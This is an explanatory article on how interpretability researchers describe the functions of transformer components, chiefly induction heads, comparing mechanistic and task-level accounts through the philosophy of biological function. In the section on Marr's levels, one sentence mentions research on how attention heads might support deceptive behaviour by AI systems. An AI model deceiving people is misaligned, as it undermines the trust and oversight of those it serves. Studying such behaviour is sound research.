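# Mechanistic and task-level functions of neural network components

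## Network components and two ways of describing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by describing their internal parts and how those parts interact. Researchers ascribe functions to these parts, much as physiologists do to organs. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a component as an entity inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and puts out an activation, which is a number or list of numbers that later parts can use. A component may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information from one place in a text to another) or a feature direction (a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers treat as one unit).

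A network component can be described in two ways. A mechanistic description states the operation the component performs on its inputs, while a task-level description states what it contributes to something the whole model does. Induction heads, a kind of attention head found in language models, have been described in both ways. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an induction head as implementing a simple algorithm that finds the previous occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads as components that "implement in-context learning". In-context learning occurs when a model uses information in its prompt to get better at prediction or at a task, without any change to its weights.

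Both descriptions could be true of the same head, but they are not equivalent, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A head might have both functions at once, or one might be its function and the other only a consequence of it. Philosophers of biology have debated the same question about hearts and brain regions. A heart, for example, pumps blood, and by doing so supplies the animal's tissues with oxygen.

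### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Between input and output, each position carries a long list of numbers, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as a numerical code for the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream serves as a communication channel between layers and does no processing itself.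 What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless another layer cancels it.

Two kinds of layer add to the stream. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Because these outputs are added, it is reasonable to ask what a single head contributes.

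Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into a rule for where to look and a rule for what to write. The query-key map, or QK map, supplies the rule for where to look. It takes the stream xᵢ at the current position and the stream xⱼ at the same or an earlier position, and gives the pair a score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

The head converts its scores for all available positions into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output-value map, or OV map, supplies the rule for what to write:

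output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here W_QK and W_OV are matrices fixed by training, and "look", "read", "write" and "attend" are shorthand for these multiplications.

A head's QK and OV maps are separable. One can run an attention-only model (a transformer without MLP layers) once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. On the second run, the logits depend linearly on the tokens, through the OV maps alone. The separation also causes characteristic errors. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and of "keep … at bay". Since its QK map handles one pair of words and its OV map another, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. A mechanistic description of the head covers them along with the successes, while a description of what the head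 is good for would leave them out.

### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small attention-only models with two layers. The four-token sequence "lamp river coin lamp" is enough to illustrate the mechanism. If the sequence is repeating itself, the next token should be "river".

The first step is a previous-token head in the first layer. Its QK map gives a high score to the position just before the current one, whatever token is there, and its OV map copies that token's identity into the current position's stream. The stream at "river" then encodes both the current token, "river", and the previous one, "lamp". Similarly, the stream at "coin" now also encodes "river", and the stream at the final "lamp" also encodes "coin".

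The induction head is in the second layer. At the final "lamp", its QK map compares the current token with the traces that the previous-token head left at earlier positions. Only "river" carries a trace of "lamp", so nearly all the attention goes there. The OV map then copies "river", which raises its logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

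Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the output of the first head enters the keys, which come from the earlier positions in the comparison. Before the first layer acts, the final "lamp" and the token "river" share no information that a QK map could match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* explains that this is why the algorithm needs two layers.

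One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Their heads raise the probability of an earlier token wherever learned statistics make it a plausible continuation. An induction head doesn't depend on such statistics, so it should also work on random text. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which are unlike ordinary training data, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. They also examined the weights. If the account is right, the QK map (taken together with the previous-token head) should match tokens with themselves, and the OV map should make tokens raise their own logits. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads were at the extreme on both measures. Elhage and colleagues accept that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it.

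Weight analysis of this kind becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to tokens that earlier followed the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Researchers can apply this definition to a head in a large model without tracing the previous-token head it depends on. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a narrower measure that covers only prefix matching, the average attention weight that a head places on the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

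The name "induction head" is also used somewhat loosely. Olsson and colleagues give it to the second head of the pair, though they sometimes speak of the whole circuit, the set of connected components that together produce the behaviour. The choice affects which claims are true, because the second head does the matching and copying, but only on material that another head has prepared.

If "induction head" names only the second head, its mechanistic description is that, at each position, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. Its task-level description is that it supports in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explicitly separate the two, defining the heads by narrow copying and then trying to show that the same heads "also serve a more expansive function". They link the two by proposing that a head could match tokens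 by similarity, and so complete patterns by analogy as well as repeat text. Whether this operation explains in-context learning in large models is an empirical question, and they called their own evidence preliminary and indirect.

The task-level description also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Some researchers use the term for learning a specific task from a few examples in the prompt, such as translating English to French. Olsson and colleagues use it more generally, to mean that prediction gets better as the context gets longer. They measure it by subtracting the model's average loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token from its average loss at the 500th. A head that matters a great deal on one measure could matter little on the other.

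"Induction" also now covers more than one operation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level heads, which copy whole lexical units, such as a word that spans several tokens. Models need the token-level heads to repeat nonsense verbatim and rely on the concept-level heads for tasks such as word-level translation. In this case, a finer mechanistic description also changed the task-level description.

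### How researchers arrive at functions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, form hypotheses about each one's role, and test them. In concept-based interpretability, they first propose a concept that the network might use, then search the activations for something that corresponds to it.

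Neither starting point determines which kind of description results. Elhage and colleagues started with heads and ended up describing an operation. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) also start with heads, but they learn a gate for each one and classify the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to its effect on task performance. This label is wholly task-level, so it would stay the same even if the head turned out to work by a different operation. The field's vocabulary mixes the two kinds of description freely. For example, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) lists induction and copy heads, which are named for what they do to tokens, alongside "the function-vector heads of in-context learning".

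Reverse engineering a network is difficult from the first step, because the network's obvious parts may not be the parts that have functions. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads do too. Learned feature directions are often easier to interpret, but a different training run or method can divide the same activity differently. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of unit is a hypothesis, to be tested against evidence from larger and smaller units. Any claim that "this head has function F" therefore assumes that the head is the right unit to assign a function to.

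Three techniques supply most of the evidence.

Probing tests what information a part of the network contains. The researcher records that part's activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from the activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on fresh inputs, the property can be recovered from those activations, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the information mattered for the model's behaviour.

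Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Another version substitutes the average output over many inputs, which keeps the values that later layers receive closer to normal. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times in a study of 34 transformers over the course of training. A drop in performance on a behaviour shows that the model depends on the component for that behaviour. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because later components sometimes partly compensate for the one removed.

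Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "lamp river coin lamp" and then on "lamp glove coin lamp", saves the induction head's output at the last position of the second run, and inserts it at the same place in the first run. If the model's prediction shifts from "river" towards "glove", the head's output carries the identity of the token to copy. Patching can be more specific than ablation because the two inputs can differ in a single respect. Hu and colleagues note that its results still vary with the choice of altered input and the measure of success.

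Ablation and patching establish that a component is causally relevant. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from its causal role, since the same experimental effect often fits several accounts of what the component does. They propose stating the supposed operation first, then deriving what should change under an intervention, where it should change, and what should stay the same. For example, if the account of the induction head above is correct, ablating the previous-token head should scatter the induction head's attention but leave its OV map unchanged, so it would still copy whatever it attended to. The claim that the induction head supports in-context learning does not, by itself, yield such a prediction.

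Neuroscientists have the same problem. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, attributes it partly to limited control over interventions and partly to having too few constraints on which functions to consider. Network researchers have far better control, since they can set any activation to any value, but they have no comparable advantage in narrowing down the possible functions.

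*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) argues that explaining a component's contribution requires measuring both what it responds to (its receptive field) and what it affects (its projective field). The projective field extends through all the later layers to the model's output, so a researcher who traces the effects far enough moves from a mechanistic description to a task-level one without changing methods.

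### Level and ground

Writers easily confuse two senses of "function" that differ in level of description. A part's algorithmic function is what it does as a step in a computation, while its organismic function is what it contributes to the capacities or survival of the whole organism. These labels are not an established pair of technical terms, though related distinctions are common. The review *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) notes that neuroscientists use "function" interchangeably for abilities of the whole person, such as paying attention, for the computational operations behind those abilities, such as attentional orienting, and for the activity of the brain tissue that carries them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) speaks of attributing "mechanistic functions" to network parts by describing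 how they implement an algorithm, which is close to the algorithmic sense. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses "organismic functionalism", which is a separate idea: a family of theories that say consciousness requires organism-like functions such as self-maintenance.

Unlike an organism, a language model has no metabolism to maintain, so the nearest counterpart to an organismic function is a contribution to what the whole trained model can do. An algorithmic description also depends on the whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adopts from the philosophy of science the idea that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, so researchers must identify the phenomenon before they can decide which parts and activities belong to the mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) quotes a definition from the philosophers Bechtel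 and Abrahamsen that uses "function" for what the whole structure does and "operations" for what its parts do.

The other distinction concerns what makes it true that a part has a function. On one view, it is the part's present causal role, meaning its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it, whatever its history. On the other, it is past selection, so a part's function is the effect for which some selection process kept it. *Function*, an encyclopedia entry by Krohs, describes a range of accounts, from those that rest on a trait's evolutionary origin to those that rest only on its contribution to the organism's integrity. The heart, for example, pumps blood but also makes a sound. A selectionist can deny that making the sound is a function because evolution did not keep hearts for that effect. A defender of causal roles needs another reason, such as that the sound plays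 no part in explaining circulation.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse because they line up in the standard biological examples. Natural selection works through the survival and reproduction of whole organisms, so accounts based on selection tend to describe a part by what it does for the organism. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, propose a goal-contribution approach, which ties a part's function to goals of the organism such as survival, and so builds the organismic level into the ground. But a description based on selection can name an operation, as when we say that evolution kept the heart for pumping, and an organismic description can leave out evolution, as when we say that the heart keeps tissues supplied today.

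The table crosses the distinctions for the induction head. It is an illustration of four possible claims, not a list of findings.

| | Ground: present causal role | Ground: past selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic level** | The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. | Training kept the head's weights because matching and copying reduced prediction error on repeated text. |
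| **Organismic level** (for a network, the whole model) | The head contributes to the model's ability to learn from its prompt. | Training kept the head's weights because learning from context reduced prediction error. |

Experiments on a finished model, such as ablation and patching, can directly test the two claims in the left-hand column. The two claims in the right-hand column need evidence about the course of training, and they also assume that training can give a part a function, which is disputed. If an engineer typed the weights of an induction head into a model by hand, both claims on the left would be true of the copy if they are true of the trained original, but both claims on the right would be false.

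## The view that both descriptions fit, at different levels

If a part's function is its present causal role, an induction head can have both functions at once. It matches and copies tokens, and by doing so it contributes to a broader ability of the model. Saying that the head "only copies" would then leave out this contribution, just as saying that the heart only contracts leaves out that it pumps blood. This view draws on an analysis of function that the philosopher Robert Cummins published in 1975, and on the account of mechanisms that Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, built on it in 2001.

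### Function as a contribution to a capacity

In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins found that almost every recent account of function assumed that a statement about a part's function explains why the part is there. He rejected this assumption. One problem, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* explains, is that an artificial pump could also circulate blood, so the need for a pump can't explain why the heart in particular is present. For Cummins, a statement about function helps explain what the containing system can do, whether or not that capacity helps the system survive. If a bird species' wings stopped helping it survive, they would still have a function in an explanation of how the birds fly.

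His definition involves a system S with a capacity to ψ, a part X of that system, and an analysis A, which explains the system's capacity by the capacities of its parts and the way they are organised:

A component X has the function of φ-ing in a system S, relative to an analysis A, if and only if X can φ in S and A adequately explains S's capacity to ψ partly by appeal to X's capacity to φ in S.

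Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, applies this definition to the heart. The heart (X) pumps blood (φ-ing), which contributes to the circulatory system's (S's) capacity to deliver oxygen and calories to the tissues (ψ-ing). For an induction head, φ-ing is matching and copying, S is the model, and ψ-ing might be learning from the prompt. The definition needs both φ and ψ because a part has a function only if it does something that contributes to a capacity of the system. The mechanistic description gives φ and the task-level description gives ψ, so the two are different parts of a single statement.

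The definition is very permissive. Dirt stuck in a pipe might act as a one-way valve, and the heart makes a noise that doctors listen to, so both effects could count as functions. Cummins accepts that no objective line separates functions from side effects, because a part has a function only relative to the capacity someone wants to explain. He adds that an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are less sophisticated than the system's and different in type, and when the parts have a complex organisation. Craver complains that Cummins never says what "less sophisticated" or "different in type" means. Even so, the test is awkward for induction heads, because copying a token is hardly different in type from continuing a repeated passage, the contribution researchers can show most easily. Copying is quite different from learning a new task from examples, but the heads' contribution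 to that is much harder to show.

Craver also finds an ambiguity in a looser definition that Cummins gave in 1983, on which a function is a capacity "singled out by its role" in an analysis of the containing system. The function might be the capacity itself, with the role only picking it out from everything else the part can do, or it might be the role. A person may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing how the sparking fits into the working of an engine. The gates that Nam and colleagues train can show that a head facilitates a task without showing what it does to its inputs, while a researcher can identify a copying operation from a head's weights without knowing of any task that uses it. For a head that supports in-context learning by copying, the first reading makes copying the function and in-context learning only the reason researchers noticed it, while the second makes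 supporting in-context learning the function. Craver doesn't choose between the readings and holds that a complete description of a part's role would include both.

### One activity, three perspectives

Craver restricts Cummins's "systems" to mechanisms, whose parts must have the right arrangement in space and time for the whole to work. He contrasts the circulatory system, in which a heart and a kidney can't swap positions, with a glass of gin, which has the same volume however one stirs it. Layer order matters for induction in a transformer, although a transformer can look more like the gin because its heads add their outputs to the residual stream. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, or the induction head will have no traces to match. Several induction heads in the same layer, all raising the logit of the same token, would be closer to the gin,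 since removing one might change only the size of the increase.

Within a mechanism, Craver distinguishes three ways to describe what a part does:

- An isolated description covers what the part does by itself, up to its own boundary.
- A contextual description covers how that activity fits into a larger mechanism, so it has to mention things outside the part.
- A constitutive description covers how the part's own components produce the activity.

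Craver gives four descriptions of the heart's role: it contracts, it expels blood, it pumps blood through the circulatory system, and it distributes oxygen and calories to the body. Only the first is isolated. The other three are contextual, and each depends on more of the heart's surroundings than the one before. Expelling blood requires blood, circulating it requires suitably arranged vessels, and distributing oxygen requires blood that carries oxygen. A constitutive description would explain the heart's contraction by the contractions of its muscles. Craver admits that "isolated" is an idealisation, since the body normally influences the heartbeat, but a heart can keep contracting for a time outside the body.

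Researchers can also use the isolated description to identify which activity they need to explain by looking inside the part, and so where the lower-level mechanism begins and ends. Craver sums up the method as "Up for roles, down for mechanisms".

The philosopher William Bechtel had proposed something similar in 1986, with separate levels in nature for components, the organised system, and the environment in which the system is adaptive or not. Craver objects to treating his own three descriptions as levels of nature. For Craver, levels hold between wholes and their working parts, so the circulatory system is at one level, the heart at the next, and the heart's muscles below that. Saying that the heart distributes oxygen still describes the heart and the same contraction, but in terms of how it fits into the level above. Craver also drops Bechtel's reference to adaptation, because diseases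 have mechanisms too, and the same three descriptions apply to the parts of those mechanisms.

This is why the two descriptions of an induction head need not compete. They describe the same activity, but one includes little of its surroundings and the other a great deal.

### The same ladder for an induction head

The four descriptions of the heart have rough counterparts for an induction head. The third column lists what each description of the head assumes beyond the head itself.

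| Heart | Induction head | What the description of the head assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Scores positions with its QK map and adds vectors transformed by its OV map | Only that some numbers arrive in the residual stream |
| Expels blood | Attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises its logit | Traces left by a previous-token head, and a later step that turns the stream into logits |
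| Pumps blood through the circulatory system | Helps the model continue repeated text | Text that repeats, and other components that don't cancel the head's output |
| Distributes oxygen and calories | Supports in-context learning | The whole model, a range of prompts, and a measure of in-context learning |

The first row gives the isolated description, which holds for any input, including one that makes no sense as text. A constitutive description would break the operation down into the separate steps of the QK and OV calculations.

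The second row is the usual mechanistic description, and it already depends partly on the rest of the model. Without the previous-token head, the induction head would perform the same multiplications but would no longer find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Its copying depends less on other heads, but this copying counts as raising a token's logit only because of how the model converts the residual stream into logits at the end.

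Mechanistic and task-level descriptions therefore both rely on a component's context, though in very different amounts. This makes it harder to argue that matching and copying is the head's real function on the grounds that the head does it by itself, since only the matrix multiplications would meet that standard. Karen Neander arranged a part's effects in a similar chain and gave priority to one of them, but that requires a reason for choosing that effect over the next one in the chain.

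Each row of the ladder adds a causal claim that the row above it doesn't contain. A heart can contract without the body getting oxygen, and an attention head can match and copy while the model learns from its prompt by other means. Craver's account shows that the second and fourth rows can both be true of one head, but only experiments can show whether they are.

He regards an activity as fully integrated into a multilevel mechanism when researchers have described it in isolation, explained it by the parts below it, and shown how it fits into the organisation above it. Elhage and colleagues came close to this for repeated text in their two-layer models. In larger models, where researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour, a head may have a well-supported description in the second row but little detail above or below it.

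### Levels of mechanism and Marr's levels

"Level" has another common meaning in this literature, which comes from the vision scientist David Marr. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues recommends Marr's scheme to interpretability researchers and illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might represent the numbers in decimal and add the least significant digits first, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform those steps.

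All three descriptions apply to the whole register. Marr's levels are different questions about one thing, whereas Craver's levels relate a thing to its parts. One can therefore ask all of Marr's questions about the induction head alone. At the computational level, the head promotes the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the algorithmic level, it compares the current token with stored traces and copies from the best match. At the implementation level, it does this using particular numbers in W_QK and W_OV. One can ask the same questions about the whole model.

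The distinction between task-level and mechanistic descriptions of a head doesn't match Marr's distinction between the computational level and the lower levels. He and colleagues, who apply Marr's levels to deception by AI systems, place the question of how individual attention heads support deceptive behaviour at the implementation level, although the answer would be a task-level description. Conversely, "matching and copying", a mechanistic description, is roughly a description of the head itself at the computational level.

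The evidence needed is different too. Showing that a register correctly carries out the decimal algorithm also shows that it adds, because "adds" is a more abstract description of the same process. Causal abstraction, which matches interventions on a simple model to interventions on a detailed one, can test such claims in networks. But "supports in-context learning" is not a more abstract description of copying, so a researcher could understand a head's algorithm completely and still not know how much the model depends on it when learning from a prompt.

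### Mechanistic explanation applied to networks

Several philosophers have argued that neural networks suit this kind of explanation. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), propose that researchers investigate complex AI systems as they would organisms, because training gives the components roles that programmers did not plan. Researchers would divide a capacity into simpler ones (decomposition), assign each to a part of the network (localisation) and, where possible, rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

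Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found that it spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. They grouped neurons by what they respond to, then traced the connections backwards. Simple filters combine into rough line detectors, then into detectors for lines and early curves, and finally into curve detectors. To rule out that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that their responses didn't depend on fill or colour. One of the researchers then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way.

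This is strong evidence for the lower-level descriptions. The circuit detects curves, and the hand-built copy supports the account of how its parts do so. According to Kästner and Crook, however, the work explains the network's first five layers but explains much less about how later layers use the curves to recognise objects. The copy's success doesn't show how much the detectors matter to classification.

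*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) also describes networks as nested mechanisms, and responds to the objection that they aren't genuine mechanisms. Strict accounts require a mechanistic explanation to specify every relevant part and operation. A neural network is usually an abstract specification that a computer simulates by multiplying matrices, and the nodes in its diagram don't correspond to separate physical things. Rabiza replies that descriptions of networks can count as "mechanism sketches", which leave out physical details but still limit what any physical realisation can be like. He also argues that computing systems are mechanisms with purposes. The first reply is enough for the both-at-once view, because an induction head can have a role in a computation without anyone specifying which chips perform it, and Craver's account of roles doesn't require purposes.

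*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* uses the idea of nested mechanisms to question whether a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule without deciding which is the real level of the mechanism. When researchers break a network's activity into feature directions, the number of features depends on their settings, and a single feature may split into several finer ones. Many regard this as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right units. The paper instead recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes may call for different, even cross-cutting, models of the same system. On this view, describing induction heads in terms of heads and in terms of feature directions could both be useful, even if their boundaries don't match.

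### Whether the levels depend on the investigator

The most serious objection starts from Craver's own view that functional description ultimately depends on an observer's decision about what is of interest. In 2001 he wrote that a contextual description relies on a shared assumption that the larger capacity matters. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival" because of this dependence on the observer, a position known as function perspectivalism.

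According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, anyone who accepts that function attributions depend on the observer's interests can't also hold that mechanisms have an objective hierarchy of levels. Researchers need to attribute functions before they can say which causal interactions belong to a mechanism. Craver and many other philosophers of mechanism hold that causes operate only between things at the same level, so those interactions fix the mechanism's levels. The levels determine what counts as a component of what. If the function attributions depend on the observer's interests, then so do the choice of interactions, the levels and the components.

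The paper uses a grandfather clock to argue that identifying parts already requires some idea of function, so researchers cannot identify the parts first and attribute functions later. The clock seems to divide naturally into gears, weights and a cabinet, but one could also divide it into left and right halves, or into metal and wood. Only an idea of what the clock does favours the first division. The argument has some force for networks, since researchers can choose between neurons, heads and feature directions as the parts.

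A case from neuroscience shows that two hierarchies can conflict. Suppose neuron P sends a signal to neuron Q across a synapse. In an explanation of synaptic firing, P and Q interact, so they are at the same level. But groups of neurons also generate electromagnetic fields that can alter the firing of individual neurons, a process called ephaptic coupling. If Q belongs to a group whose field influences P, then an explanation of that influence puts the field and P at the same level. Q is a component of the field, so it is one level below P in that explanation.

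The paper states the condition that such cases break. Let F(x) contain everything connected to x by a chain of part–whole relations, leaving out x itself, and let [x] contain everything connected to x by a chain of causal interactions. A strict hierarchy requires that, for every x in the mechanism,

F(x) ∩ [x] = ∅

In words, nothing can be both a part (or a whole) of x and causally connected to it. In the example, let x be the field. Q is in F(x) because it is one of the field's components, and it is also in [x] because the field acts on P, which acts on Q.

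Transformers offer a loose parallel. In the usual account of an induction head, the output of a previous-token head acts on the induction head, which puts the two heads at the same level. But the induction head's QK map receives the whole residual stream, which includes more than that output. If one treats the stream as what acts on the induction head, the previous-token head's output is a component of the stream and so belongs a level lower. Both descriptions are accurate, and a researcher might prefer the first for studying how the two heads interact and the second for studying everything that influences attention.

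The objection succeeds against the claim that a network contains a single, fixed hierarchy of levels with a place for each function, but the view that both descriptions fit doesn't need that claim. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* grants that causal interactions and part–whole relations can be objective even if functions and levels aren't. An investigator's interests determine which of a model's capacities to study, such as improving its predictions over a long text or translating from a few examples. Whether a particular head contributes to that capacity, and by how much, is then a matter of fact.

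On this view, neither description gives the head's one true function. A head has as many functions as there are capacities it helps to explain, and these may include the model's characteristic errors as well as its successes. Those who want a single true function need an account of functions that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Such an account might appeal to a part's history or to objective goals such as survival, though appealing to goals may only shift the problem to the goals. One of the paper's authors accepts perspectivalism and gives up the objective hierarchy, while the other continues to look for objective functions. Coelho Mollo's *Against computational perspectivalism* describes a related effort to give an objective account of computation in physical systems. Even if that succeeded for networks, it would not by itself settle which of a head's contributions is its function.

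Malfunction is a harder problem for the both-at-once view. Craver says that a broken kidney still has a function because we can recognise it as a kidney by its position, shape and connections, and we know what kidneys generally contribute. Nothing comparable in a transformer's architecture marks a head as an induction head, and in large models researchers identify these heads by the matching and copying they perform. A head that stopped doing this would no longer count as an induction head. We can use present causal roles to describe what a head does and what depends on it, but they give little basis for saying that a head has failed to do what it should.

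## Whether training gives components purposes

In glomerulonephritis, the kidney's filtering structures swell and filter blood badly, but the kidney's function is still to filter blood. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, uses this case to show that function statements are normative, meaning that they set a standard for what a part is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. A part's present causal role sets no such standard. Many philosophers therefore hold that a part has a function in the full sense, one it can fail to perform, only if it has a history of selection. On this view, whether an induction head can have such a function depends on whether training counts as the right kind of history.

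### Functions as selected effects

Saying what a part's function is also seems to explain why the part is there. This is puzzling because a kidney has to exist before it can filter anything. Selected-effect theory solves the puzzle by explaining the presence of today's kidneys through what earlier kidneys did. Larry Wright gave the general form in *Functions* (1973): the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there.

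Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Garson imagines a heart whose sounds alert a doctor to a life-threatening fault, which the doctor treats. The sounds then help explain why the heart is still there, but it is odd to conclude that making sounds has become its function. Later versions specify the kind of history required. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argues that an effect is an item's function if the item descends by copying from earlier items whose having that effect helps explain why it exists. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) requires natural selection. On her account, a part's function is whatever parts of its type did that increased the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused the underlying genes to be selected.

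*Functional Analysis and the Species Design* (2017), a later paper by Neander, distinguishes a part's minimal functions, which are what it does or is disposed to do, from its proper function, which is what it is supposed to do even if it can't. She argues that physiologists use both notions, because they explain how a body works by describing a properly working one. Interpretability researchers have no comparable idea of a properly working transformer, because each training run produces a different set of parts. They can identify a head's minimal functions by experimenting on the finished model, but they would need some other basis for assigning it a proper function.

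Neither Millikan's copying nor Neander's natural selection fits a neural network in training, because its heads have no offspring. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), Garson counts an activity as a trait's function if it contributed to the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Retention is differential when some members last longer than others because of what they do, so it does not require offspring.

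Garson's main example is neural selection. In a newborn mammal, several motor neurons connect to the same muscle fibre. The connections compete, and after a few weeks usually only one remains. The surviving connection is there because of what it did, even though it has not copied itself, so his theory can give it a function that evolution never specifically selected for. The reference to a population limits the theory. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist erosion, but Garson denies that resisting erosion is their function, since the rocks do not affect one another's chances of lasting.

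In an earlier paper, *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), he also distinguished neural selection from neural construction. A brain can build a useful connection without eliminating competing ones, and on his theory, this process does not give the connection a new function.

### What gradient descent keeps

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures its loss L, and calculates how L would respond to a tiny change in each weight w. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

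w_new = w_old − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight that contributes nothing gradually shrinks.

Natural selection acts on variants that already exist and have had their effects. In gradient descent, each weight has only one value at a time, and the algorithm calculates which way to move it, so the rejected alternatives never exist. Training does involve another kind of variation, though, because the weights start at random values and some heads begin slightly closer than others to a useful operation.

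Retention has to apply to operations, such as matching and copying, rather than to heads or weights. The architecture fixes the number of heads, so even a useless head stays in the model. The weights of a useful head may change at almost every step, but the operation it performs can last through thousands of updates.

A toy example shows that the same training rule can either select among parts or merely adjust them. Suppose parts A and B, with strengths a and b, both help a network reach a target of 1. One unit of A is worth two units of B, so the remaining error is e = 1 − a − 0.5b. Each part consists of two weights in series, which start out equal and positive, and the part's strength is their product. Gradient descent on ½e², with a weight decay of 0.1 and very small steps, changes the strengths at these rates:

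da/dt = 2a(e − 0.1)

db/dt = 2b(0.5e − 0.1)

While the error is above 0.2, both parts grow. Once it falls below 0.2, A keeps growing but B shrinks to zero as the error settles at 0.1. Without A, B would have levelled off at a strength of 1.6. B disappears because A does the job better, much as one neuron's connection to a muscle fibre displaces another's.

If each part is instead a single weight, the rates become da/dt = e − 0.1a and db/dt = 0.5e − 0.1b, and both parts remain, with strengths of about 0.74 and 0.37. Training has matched each part's strength to its usefulness. In the first version, a part's growth depends on how much of it already exists, as in a reproducing population, but here it does not.

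Attention heads resemble the first version in that their QK and OV maps are each products of two trained matrices. Heads could therefore compete, but the toy example can't show how common this is. Without weight decay, B would grow until the error reached zero and then stay constant. The optimisers used for large models also rescale the step for each weight, and this changes which component wins.

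A defender of selected functions can say that training keeps an operation because it reduces loss, which is the kind of explanation Wright's formula requires. The critic can reply that training is closer to construction than to selection, since the program calculates how to improve each weight instead of letting rivals compete. On Garson's theory, the answer probably varies between components, because a head would have a selected function if it displaced others but not if training shaped it without competition. Nicholas Shea's looser theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), avoids this split. It allows learning from feedback to give a state a function by stabilising it, whether or not anything was eliminated. Gradient descent fits this theory much more easily than Garson's.

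### Selected functions in language models

Philosophers have mostly applied these theories to language models to ask whether a model's internal states represent anything. A representation can be wrong, and a state's failure to perform its function would explain how. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some states of language models are about the world, even when the models are trained only on text. In the version published in 2026, such a state must have the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

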